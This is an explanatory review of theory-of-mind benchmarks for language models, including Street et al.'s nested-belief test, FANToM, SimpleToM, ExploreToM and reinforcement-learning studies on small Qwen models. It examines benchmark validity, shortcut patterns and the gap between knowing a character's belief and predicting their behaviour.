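Street and colleagues built their test of higher-order belief from seven stories of about 200 words each, on subjects such as infidelity, competition at work and a death. Each story comes with 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten are about nested mental states, and ten of matching length are about facts, to check whether the person or model can follow and remember a sentence that complicated.

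Street and colleagues collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, or about 209 per statement. Each person saw only one statement, so nobody could improve with practice. The researchers count the reader's own mental state as the first order, so their sixth order would be the fifth in Hi-ToM. The table uses their numbering and gives the percentage correct.

| | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | All nested | Facts |
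|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 93 | 82 | 98 | 82 | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 93 | 89 | 94 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 95 | 79 | 77 | 71 | 84 | 94 |
| PaLM | 64 | 55 | 59 | 61 | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 41 | 53 | 63 |

For the human row, the researchers took the majority answer to each statement, so that people, like the models, had one answer per statement. The row therefore doesn't show how well a typical person did. If 60% of people judged each statement correctly, the human score would be 100%. GPT-4 matched the score of a group's majority answers, which is usually harder than matching an individual's score.

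According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 outperformed adults at the sixth order, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers used only 14 statements at each order and presented each in four ways, for a total of 56 answers. At the sixth order, GPT-4 got 52 right and people got 46. The difference, equivalent to one and a half statements, was not statistically significant. At the fifth order, people's lead over GPT-4 was significant.

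The scores also don't fall steadily with depth. People improved from 82% at the fourth order to 98% at the fifth. Street and colleagues suggest that a new mental process may begin at the fifth order, and that GPT-4 could have picked it up from human writing. With only 14 statements per order, it seems more likely that some of the fourth-order statements were harder. However, Street and colleagues found nothing unusual about those statements, and Flan-PaLM's scores kept falling. Later work found that no statement in the set has an effective order above three, which is another reason not to read much into the differences between columns.

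The factual statements help in interpreting the failures. The paper describes GPT-3.5 and PaLM as good at facts but poor at theory of mind, yet they scored 63% and 60% on the factual statements, where guessing would give 50%. Both models had trouble with these statements whether or not the statements mentioned anyone's mind. PaLM also answered "true" 73% of the time when "true" was the first option and 47% when "false" was. GPT-4 showed no such effect.

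### Playing against an opponent

Story-based tasks test literal theory of mind. Sohail and colleagues tested functional theory of mind, asking whether models can use a guess about an opponent's thinking to win a game. They compared 251 people with 2,099 separate runs of DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee gains by shirking if the employer doesn't inspect. The employer was a computer program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would change the employee's expectations. Each game lasted 150 rounds. In one condition, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

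| | Average payoff (cents) | Average payoff with prediction | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | About 27 (in points) | Not tested | Not tested |

Sohail and colleagues conclude that the extra step helped because it improved the models' reasoning about the opponent. But two of the three models predicted no better than chance and still earned far more with it. Without the extra step, DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%, a pattern that an employer that tracks choices can easily exploit. Anything that made them vary their choices would probably have raised their payoffs. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more.

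The researchers also fitted mathematical descriptions of strategy to the choices. The most sophisticated, called influence play, describes a player who predicts the opponent's move and also considers how their own moves will affect the opponent. It gave the best fit for people and GPT-5, and for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they made predictions first. This result calls for caution because the best of a few descriptions can still fit poorly, and Gemini's stated predictions were worse than guessing. Simulated players using influence play closely matched how often people switched, but when fitted to GPT-5 they switched in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself.

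The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves labelled by neutral letters when models played. It used three computer opponents of increasing sophistication, the simplest of which did not reason about the other player's thinking. GPT-5 outscored people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better, people did slightly worse, and DeepSeek did much worse.

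This comparison wasn't entirely fair to the people. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that people had three seconds per move and had to remember the earlier rounds, while the models had no time limit and a written record of the last ten rounds. A player could also learn to exploit the pattern in a fixed-rule opponent's moves without thinking of it as anyone's strategy. GPT-5's result is good evidence that it can adapt to an opponent, but weaker evidence that it does so by representing what the opponent believes.

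### Whether human tests stay valid for models

Psychologists ask a child where Sally will look because the answer is supposed to indicate something about the child's wider abilities. Hu and colleagues describe how researchers came to treat passing the Sally-Anne test as the same thing as being able to attribute a false belief, and that ability as the same thing as having theory of mind. Either assumption could hold well enough for children but fail for a model.

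Strachan and colleagues give a reason to doubt the first. For a person, the hard part of a false-belief task is setting aside their own knowledge of where the object is. A language model may have no point of view to set aside. It still has to avoid naming a location just because the story mentioned it last, but it could do that without the ability that the test measures in children.

The second identity depends on how performance on one test relates to performance on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two standards from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

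Theory-of-mind tests don't clearly meet the first standard even in people. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports an average correlation of only 0.089, across 27 samples, between the strange stories and a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. *Socio-demographic and political predictors of Theory of Mind in adulthood* also notes that the measures typically don't correlate well, and *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* treats theory of mind as several abilities. This may be partly because many adults score near the top, which leaves little variation to correlate. The correlations are probably stronger in young children, who improve at many of these tasks as they get older. But an adult's pass is a weak guide to that person's other social abilities, so researchers should expect no more from a model's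 pass.

There is some evidence that the tests converge when given to models. With the extra faux pas controls included, GPT-4 did best, GPT-3.5 second and LLaMA2 worst on every test in Strachan's battery that separated them. But the models would probably rank in the same order on an arithmetic test. Street and colleagues' results have the same problem, since the two models that did well on nested beliefs were also the two that did well on plain facts. Neither study can distinguish a general theory of mind from general competence with text.

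*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence against a single ability underlying theory-of-mind tasks. It compared successive versions of openly available models, including the Llama, Phi and Mistral families. Every family improved on the easiest task, which mainly required reading comprehension, but the theory-of-mind tasks on which they improved varied by family. No model averaged above 0.6 on false belief. If one ability lay behind these tasks, their scores should have risen together more often.

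Testing this properly would take many different models. Psychologists calculate correlations from hundreds of people who differ from one another, but Sohail's 2,099 agents were runs of only four models. Runs of the same model were so alike that the researchers could not reliably relate fitted strategies to behaviour, although they had done so for people.

Soubki and Rambow separately warn that checking a test on people can't reveal patterns that only a machine would exploit. They surveyed 16 studies and found that none reporting better-than-human scores had checked for such patterns. They include EPITOME and the tests by Strachan and by Street in this group. They also trained three small language models, each with fewer than 250 million parameters, on four other benchmarks. The small models averaged over 90% on BigToM, one of the benchmarks with better-than-human scores, but between 49% and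 66% on FANToM, where large models had done worse than people.

A high score for such a small model suggests that a benchmark is easy or contains exploitable patterns, but it doesn't show that a large model without that training used those patterns. The criticism also seems too harsh on Strachan and colleagues, because Soubki and Rambow count any step that rules out machine-specific shortcuts as a check, and the three endings to Michael's story ruled out such shortcuts for faux pas.

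Street and colleagues have become more cautious about their results. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they wrote that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity for ToM", but they left this out of the 2026 journal version. They still argue that a model should be credited with an ability even if it works differently from a person, as long as its process is general and robust. That is a reasonable standard, but true-or-false judgements about seven stories can't show that a model meets it. They suggest testing the same models on other tasks, including predicting what a character will do because of a belief.

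## Scoring several questions about one belief together: FANToM and SimpleToM

Some benchmarks test whether a model keeps track of what someone knows by asking several questions that all depend on the same gap in that person's knowledge. If Kailey hasn't heard about Linda's new dog, for example, the model should say that Kailey doesn't know its breed, leave her out of a list of people who do, and predict that she won't ask how the golden retriever is settling in. A model that gets one of these right and another wrong may have reached the right answer without keeping track of what Kailey knows.

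### One gap, six kinds of question

In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) had davinci-003 write 256 conversations in which a few people chat about a topic such as pets or retirement. Now and then someone leaves to get a coffee or take a call, and later comes back. The researchers chose conversations because written stories often reveal the answer with sentences such as "Carlos did not see this". GPT-4 wrote questions about what each absent person missed, and the researchers dropped the 8.6% of question sets in which human checkers found errors.

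In one conversation, Kailey is getting coffee when Linda tells David and Sally that she has a golden retriever. Six kinds of question follow:

| Kind of question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
| Belief, two options | The same question | "Kailey does not know the breed" |
| Who can answer, list | Who knows the correct answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
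| Who can answer, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
| Who has the information, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who has the information, yes/no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

The yes/no questions cover each character in turn, including Kailey. A model could choose "Kailey does not know the breed" and then list Kailey among the people who know it. A benchmark with only the two-option question would mark the model correct.

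The table below gives results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and for Flan-T5-XL, a small open model that the researchers trained on other FANToM conversations. The joint score in the last row leaves out the free answers, which people did not have to give.

| | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step | Flan-T5-XL, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, two options | 93.8% | 73.3% | 80.6% | 93.4% |
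| Who can answer, list | 90.6% | 37.8% | 51.1% | 78.7% |
| Who can answer, yes/no | not asked | 85.9% | 88.5% | 86.7% |
| Who has the information, list | 90.6% | 36.4% | 63.6% | 75.0% |
| Who has the information, yes/no | not asked | 90.3% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| All of these right | 87.5% | 12.3% | 26.6% | 53.7% |

Apart from GPT-4 and the trained Flan-T5, no model had a joint score above 7%. These figures are now out of date, and they were unstable even at the time. When Kim and colleagues retested the same snapshot of GPT-4 in October 2023, its step-by-step joint score was 14.8%.

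The comparison with people is also uneven. Eleven students answered a total of 32 sets, so their 87.5% score means they got 28 sets right. They skipped the yes/no questions, which would have been redundant for someone who had just made the lists. A model therefore had to get seven or eight more answers right per set, and joint scoring magnifies occasional errors, as it did on ToMBench.

Occasional errors can't explain all of GPT-4's drop, though. It scored 90.3% on the 2,689 yes/no questions about who has the information. This score approximates plain accuracy, so GPT-4 made about 260 errors. Even if every error fell in a different set, GPT-4 would have answered all of these questions correctly in at least 63% of the 703 sets. But it got both the yes/no questions and the matching list right in only 29%, so in at least a third of the sets it judged every character correctly one at a time but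 gave a wrong list. With step-by-step prompting, the same calculation shows that this happened in at least 12% of the sets.

When asked to list who knew something, models more often included someone who didn't know than left out someone who did. Step-by-step prompting reduced the first kind of error but, for most models, increased the second.

### Shared words

In many reading tests, a model can find the right answer by matching words. "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" shares most of its words with "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", which the conversation answers. A model that ignored "would Kailey think" would still have been right if Kailey had been in the room.

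In FANToM, a model that picks the option sharing more words with the conversation tends to get the answer wrong. The wrong option here, "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever", repeats words from the conversation, while the right one is that Kailey doesn't know. Davinci-003 chose the right option only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, most likely because of the shared words in the wrong options.

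This defence does not prevent the opposite shortcut. The belief questions focus on people who missed something, so a program that always picked the option with less overlap would do well without checking who was there. Flan-T5 could have reached 93.4% after training by using such a rule. But the rule doesn't help with the list and yes/no questions, which also cover people who did hear the information and so serve as true-belief controls.

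Flan-T5 made many mistakes, but they clustered in the same sets, as they would if it misjudged who had heard something and then answered consistently. It got every question about who has the information right in 54.4% of sets, and its joint score was 53.7%, so in nearly all of those sets it got everything else right too. If its errors on the belief, "who can answer" and "who has the information" questions had been independent, its joint score would have been below 30%. This clustering suggests that Kim and colleagues are wrong to take the joint score as a sign that even a trained model doesn't reason coherently.

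### From awareness to behaviour

Apart from some purely factual ones, FANToM's questions all ask what someone believes or knows. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models can also draw conclusions from it. Each of their 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

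- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the reader has to realise that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept those that all three human annotators approved. The table shows some of the results. GPT-5 is the newest model in the study. Random guessing would score 50% on each question.

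| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

People who answered the questions for a sample of 50 stories showed a much smaller drop.

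In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o correctly answered that the neighbour doesn't know about the snake. But when asked to predict what the neighbour would do, it reasoned step by step that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake and wrongly concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

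The near-perfect awareness scores are less impressive than they look because every story is about someone who is unaware, so the right answer to the first question is always "no". Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model was probably just biased toward "no". Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because a model can answer those from the facts alone, but pairing each story with a true-belief version would have revealed such a bias. For example, if Mary had opened the can and looked inside, all the right answers would be different.

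Another problem with the judgement question is that the annotators didn't check whether the action was reasonable, only that the person would be unaware and that the two actions fitted. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach. A coworker who doesn't know this invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this unreasonable because the coworker hadn't considered that William might have reasons to decline. The official answer is "reasonable", but some people would agree with Claude.

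Such cases probably can't explain scores as low as 15%. Gu and colleagues also tried other wordings, such as asking whether it was wrong of Mary to pay, and three strong models still scored below 30% each time. A model that gives a negative answer about any action with a bad outcome would fail all of these versions.

### What prompting recovers

Models did much better with help:

| Help given | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
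|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
| A reminder of its own answer about awareness | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| Step by step, thinking about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 77.8% |
| The last two together | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

Once a hint drew their attention to Mary's ignorance, the models could usually predict her behaviour from it. Gu and colleagues see the need for such specific hints as a sign of fragility, since nobody gives them to an assistant in ordinary use. The hints may also exaggerate what the models can do. Telling a model to think about awareness suggests that someone in the story is unaware, which is true in every story. Without true-belief stories, we can't tell whether the hint improves the reasoning or just shifts the answers in the right direction.

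In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) give two possible explanations for the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or they may have it but fail to use it. The researchers tested three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and combining the reminder with brief training on an answered question from the same family of scenarios raised it to 69.7%. Putting the answered question in the prompt instead raised behaviour to 66.0%, but judgement fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

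They conclude that ordinary testing understates what these models can achieve, but that the recovery doesn't prove the models already had the required knowledge. The fall on the judgement question supports this caution, because a model that had simply started using what it knew about Mary should have improved on both questions.

### Choosing whom to help

Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* with an earlier test, Thinking for Doing, which uses stories from ToMi. In one story, Owen thinks a suit is in the cupboard, but Nathan moved it to a basket after Owen left. The researchers added that both men plan to use the suit soon, and the model had to choose whom it would most like to help by providing information. The answer is Owen, since Nathan knows where the suit is.

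| Model | Belief questions | Choice of whom to help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% |
| Guessing | 50% | 26% |

People found the choice easy. Twenty of them judged about 80 stories, and at least 17 agreed on every one.

Zhou and colleagues gave the models different hints to find out what made the task difficult. Stating that Owen would look in the cupboard helped a lot. So did saying that the useful information was about an object's location, even though this hint didn't mention Owen or his belief. Spelling out that both containers were in the same room made little difference. They conclude that the main difficulty was working out which inference mattered. GPT-4's score rose to 71% when a prompt asked it to predict what might happen next and then consider which action would help with any problems.

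The location hint's success could also mean that the models found the question vague. People managed without the hint, but they may be more used to guessing what kind of help someone needs. The task is closer to functional theory of mind than a question about where Owen will look, but unlike a partner in a game, Owen never reacts to the model's choice.

Models can still answer incorrectly when they are given the relevant beliefs. Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a benchmark about how people's mental states change over several scenes. They gave the three models tables of the correct mental states, and the best one still got only 42.2% of the questions right.

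### Asking for the beliefs themselves

OmniToM, the benchmark in which models write out what every character believes, is another way to check whether a model that answers correctly has tracked the characters' beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues compared these written beliefs with answers to ToMBench's own questions about the same stories and found that the models ranked differently on the two tasks. Gemma-3 27B came second at writing out beliefs but last of nine models at answering the questions, where it scored 54%. They also found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but wrote that a character knew about an event that happened while that character was absent.

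Models listed the facts of a story more reliably than they listed who believed them. When researchers supplied the beliefs and asked models to label them, one of the hardest labels was whether information was private, shared or public. Accuracy on this label ranged from 56% to 75%.

OmniToM's scores depend heavily on which models are used for marking. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama-3.3 70B as the judge of which beliefs matched raised scores for writing out beliefs by 14 to 19 points. When Mistral-Large replaced Claude in writing the expected beliefs, the top two models swapped places. The broad order of the models stayed the same after both changes, so OmniToM is better at comparing models than at measuring how much of a story any one of them understood.

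A written list is also just another output, so it may omit a belief because it is obvious, or include one that the model wouldn't use to answer a question. When the list and the answer disagree, at least one is a poor guide to how the model handles the story, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

### What a contradiction proves

If a model kept one stable record of who had heard what and used it for every question, its answers about Kailey would agree. Contradictory answers are therefore evidence that it doesn't do this. The model may work out a new answer each time, guided by the wording of the question, or it may have a record that it uses for only some questions.

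But the format of a question can change a model's answer for reasons that have nothing to do with minds. Gu and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM's judgement questions without any help, and it scored 54.6% in one study and 26.2% in the other. The studies used slightly different versions of the model. Gu and colleagues had the model write the letter of its answer, while Saxena and colleagues took the option it gave the highest probability. The stories were the same, so the 28-point difference can't come from how hard it is to reason about the characters.

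Matched questions that don't mention knowledge or belief would help separate the two explanations. In Linda's conversation, "Who was there when Linda mentioned her golden retriever?" has the same answer as "Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever?" A researcher could ask each question in two ways, by requesting a list of names and by asking about one person at a time. If GPT-4's lists were equally bad for both questions, its problem would be with making lists. FANToM doesn't include this control, because its purely factual questions all call for free-form answers.

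SimpleToM could include a similar control with no people. Suppose a smoke alarm has a dead battery and the kitchen fills with smoke. A model that answers that the alarm has no power, but then predicts that it will go off, fails to apply its own answer in the same way. If models did well on questions about the alarm but badly on those about Mary, the difficulty in applying their answers would be specific to mental states.

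Inconsistency doesn't show that theory of mind is absent either, because people are inconsistent too. In one laboratory task, which Gu and colleagues cite, a person follows instructions from a "director" who can't see all of the objects. Adults often reach for an object hidden from the director, even though they can work out what the director sees. Psychologists take this as evidence that working out someone's perspective and using it are separate steps. A model that fails at the second step may have a more severe form of the same limitation.

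Perfect consistency would not prove that a model tracks beliefs, either. A program that treated everyone in a conversation as knowing everything would give consistent answers about Kailey, but they would all be wrong. FANToM's joint score therefore requires the answers to be correct as well as consistent.

The right fix for the inconsistency depends on its cause. Gu and colleagues imagine an assistant that has read about a banned growth hormone in the burgers at a restaurant where Matt, a professional athlete, often eats. If the assistant predicts that Matt will refuse the burger, it has no reason to warn him. A developer could instruct it to consider what Matt knows, which should be enough if the model only needs prompting. But if the instruction merely makes the model more inclined to say that people are unaware, the assistant will also warn athletes who have already heard the news, and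 testing on SimpleToM's stories would not reveal the difference.

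## Training small models on the tests: ExploreToM and reinforcement learning

Developers can train a model on similar stories to improve its scores on these tests. If a very small model scores high after a few thousand examples, it may have learned to track beliefs, or the stories may follow a pattern that lets it answer correctly without tracking them.

ToMi's templates can produce thousands of stories, but the stories are too similar. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced ExploreToM, a program that generates more varied stories and searches for ones that a chosen model gets wrong.

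### Searching for stories that a model fails

ExploreToM first has a language model suggest a setting with characters, rooms, an object, containers and conversation topics. Suggesting them together avoids mismatches such as an apple in a bottle, which can occur when a template picks each item at random.

The plot is a sequence of actions from a fixed list. Characters can enter or leave a room, move the object to another container or room, change it (by salting an apple, for example), chat about a topic, or tell others what has happened, privately or in front of everyone. A character may also watch an action in secret, or miss it while distracted.

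As in the hat story, the program records the facts and everyone's beliefs. It updates these records after each action, using code the researchers wrote for that kind of action. Suppose Anne and Beth are in the kitchen and Beth salts an apple while Diane secretly watches. All three now know that the apple is salted. Anne and Beth each know that the other knows, but neither knows that Diane does. The program takes its questions and answers from these records without using a language model. The answers seem reliable, since a human annotator agreed with 99% of them in a check of 100 questions about 12 plots.

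There are too many possible plots to test them all, so ExploreToM extends a plot three actions at a time and tests the target model on each partial story. It uses A*, a standard search method, to continue from the partial story *s* with the lowest value of *f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*). The first term, *g*(*s*), is the share of questions about the story that the model answers correctly, so the search favours stories that the model fails. The second term, *h*(*s*), is 0.1 times the share of 50 random continuations that don't meet requirements the researcher has set, such as the number of characters. Each search can test up to 50 partial stories.

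A language model can then rewrite the finished plot in natural prose, one action at a time, while another check confirms that no character's beliefs have changed. The annotator agreed with only 89% of the answers for rewritten stories, so Sclar and colleagues used the bare plots for testing and kept the rewritten ones for training.

### Scores on stories chosen for failure

The researchers ran the search against GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral, with 18 combinations of actions and 90 stories for each. On first-order questions, Llama and Mixtral each averaged 0% on their worst combination, and GPT-4o averaged 9%. GPT-4o's 9% came from stories in which people only enter, leave and move things between containers and rooms. On stories with private chats, it averaged up to 77%.

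These figures don't show how often the models fail in general. Suppose a model fails one story in ten, and a search keeps the worst of every 50 unrelated stories. Each set of 50 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), so the model would score close to 0% on the stories the search keeps, even though it passes 90% of all stories. ExploreToM has fewer independent chances to find a failure because its partial stories overlap, but it also steers its search towards failures. The published low points are also the lowest of 18 averages.

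Sclar and colleagues also tested each model on the stories chosen to be hard for the other two. These scores cover 1,000 randomly sampled questions about first- and second-order beliefs.

| Stories chosen because this model failed them | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral | 68% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-4o scored 7 to 13 points higher on stories chosen against another model than on stories chosen against GPT-4o itself, so some of the difficulty was specific to GPT-4o. The models probably also share some weaknesses, since stories chosen against one remained hard for the others. The paper gives no scores for plots picked at random, which would show how much of the difficulty came from the search. Still, each story a model fails is a real counterexample, as Ullman's were, and a developer can run a new search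 whenever a model learns to pass the old stories.

Many of the models' failures are on questions where no character is mistaken. Sclar and colleagues separated questions whose answer depends on which character they ask about from questions that every character would answer the same way. GPT-4o scored 58% on the first kind and 37% on the second, and the other two models had similar gaps. The researchers conclude that models are bad at tracking what happens in a story, which they need to do before they can track beliefs about it.

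An example in the paper suggests another cause. Sarah puts a prototype in a filing cabinet, and David leaves. Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest while Sarah is still there. GPT-4o correctly answered that David would look in the cabinet, but it gave the same answer for Sarah. ChatGPT had made the same mistake about Natalie's ring. A model that has learned to give false-belief answers will do badly on questions where every character's belief is true, so a search for its failures will collect those questions.

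### Fine-tuning on the generated stories

Sclar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, on 79,700 ExploreToM questions with their answers. Its accuracy on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%. The gains on other tests varied:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1 score) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

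The improvement was largest on the tests that most resemble the training stories. ToMi's characters only enter, leave and move objects, and ExploreToM's stories include all three actions. FANToM's conversations are very different from the training stories, and performance on them did not improve. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to the length of the conversations, which can exceed 1,000 tokens, while no training example had more than 300.

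Sclar and colleagues varied the share of training stories that required theory of mind and found that a high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi. Such stories are uncommon unless someone selects for them. In roughly 70% to 87% of randomly generated plots, depending on the number of characters and moves, every character would give the same answer to every question. The researchers suspect that ordinary training text, such as news articles, also rarely requires theory of mind.

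### Rewarding right answers

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model writes several attempts at each question, and a program scores them, mainly by comparing the final answer with the answer key. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely, without anyone having to judge the reasoning. This method has made models much better at mathematics, where it is usually hard to reach a correct answer through bad reasoning.

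Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training set had 2,000 questions from Hi-ToM's generator, none above third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM. For comparison, they used the same questions for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce the right answer directly. The 7B model in the table is a version that can read longer texts.

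| Model | New fourth-order questions | Original Hi-ToM | ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 0.5B, untrained | 23.8% | 30.3% | 29.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B, reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 70.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 0.5B, supervised | 88.2% | 81.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 17.8% | 40.7% | 54.9% |
| Qwen 7B, reinforcement learning | 94.5% | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 93.7% | 86.5% | 81.1% |

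The 7B model scored 84.5% on Hi-ToM, well above GPT-4o's 69.0%, but the comparison favours the 7B model. It had been trained on 2,000 questions with the same conventions, whereas GPT-4o was tested without the list of assumptions that normally comes with each Hi-ToM story. Lu and colleagues left the list out because it hadn't helped the untrained models. The smallest model's rise from 23.8% to 85.8% is more surprising, because it is tiny by current standards and had never been trained on a fourth-order question.

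Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning for the 7B model and better for the 0.5B model. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to pass these benchmarks without explicit, human-like reasoning. They are right about written reasoning, but a network could track beliefs internally and write down only the answer. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell almost to zero, perhaps because the models had learned to answer without working anything out. After reinforcement learning, it was nearly unchanged.

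The models' written reasoning is a more direct reason to doubt that they learned to reason about mental states. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM accuracy rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and found it in all the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

In one story, Ella leaves while a tomato is in a red envelope, and other characters then move the tomato. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The prompt used the words "reasoning process here" to mark where the model should write its reasoning. The 0.5B model copied those words instead of writing any reasoning, then gave the correct answer, the red envelope.

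The 7B model kept writing long explanations that followed who had seen what. GPT-4.1 rated their quality at 0.72 out of 1, up from 0.52 before training. It rated DeepSeek-V3's explanations higher, at 0.83, but DeepSeek-V3 got only 58.7% of the fourth-order questions right, compared with 94.5% for the 7B model. If both models' answers depended on their written reasoning, the model with the better reasoning should usually have been right more often. The 7B model may get some of its answers another way.

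Lu and colleagues also added the 7B model's explanations to GPT-4o-mini's prompt, which raised its fourth-order accuracy from 30.5% to 91.8%. With each explanation's concluding sentence removed, accuracy was 77.3%. They take this as evidence that the explanations contain reusable reasoning. But the explanation of the tomato story mentions Ella's belief about the red envelope three times before the conclusion, so GPT-4o-mini could have picked out the answer without following the argument.

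### Tests left out of training

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, later published as *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026), reports a stricter test. Sarangi and Salam used reinforcement learning to train the standard 7B version of Qwen2.5 on every combination of three datasets: Hi-ToM up to third order, ExploreToM's rewritten stories, and FANToM's two-option belief questions. Each dataset supplied 900 questions.

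They left three sets of questions out of training: OpenToM's, which are about longer stories and also cover, for example, whether a character thinks a container has become fuller; FANToM's list questions, which are about the same kind of conversation as the training questions; and Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the untrained model reasoning step by step.

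| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM, two options | Hi-ToM, all orders | OpenToM (never trained on) | FANToM lists (never trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5 | 93.0 | 71.7 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
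| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 83.2 | 24.0 | 81.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0 | 91.0 | 42.5 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training raised scores on the test sets the model trained on, sometimes by a lot, but the OpenToM score stayed between 56.9% and 61.8% whatever the training data. On FANToM, one model rose from 27.0% to 91.5% on two-option questions about who believes what, but got slightly worse at listing who knew. If it had learned to follow who was present in a conversation, both scores should have risen. It could instead have learned to avoid the option that shares more words with the conversation, as Flan-T5 may have done. Sarangi and Salam tried to prevent such shortcuts by adding true-belief and factual questions to the training set.

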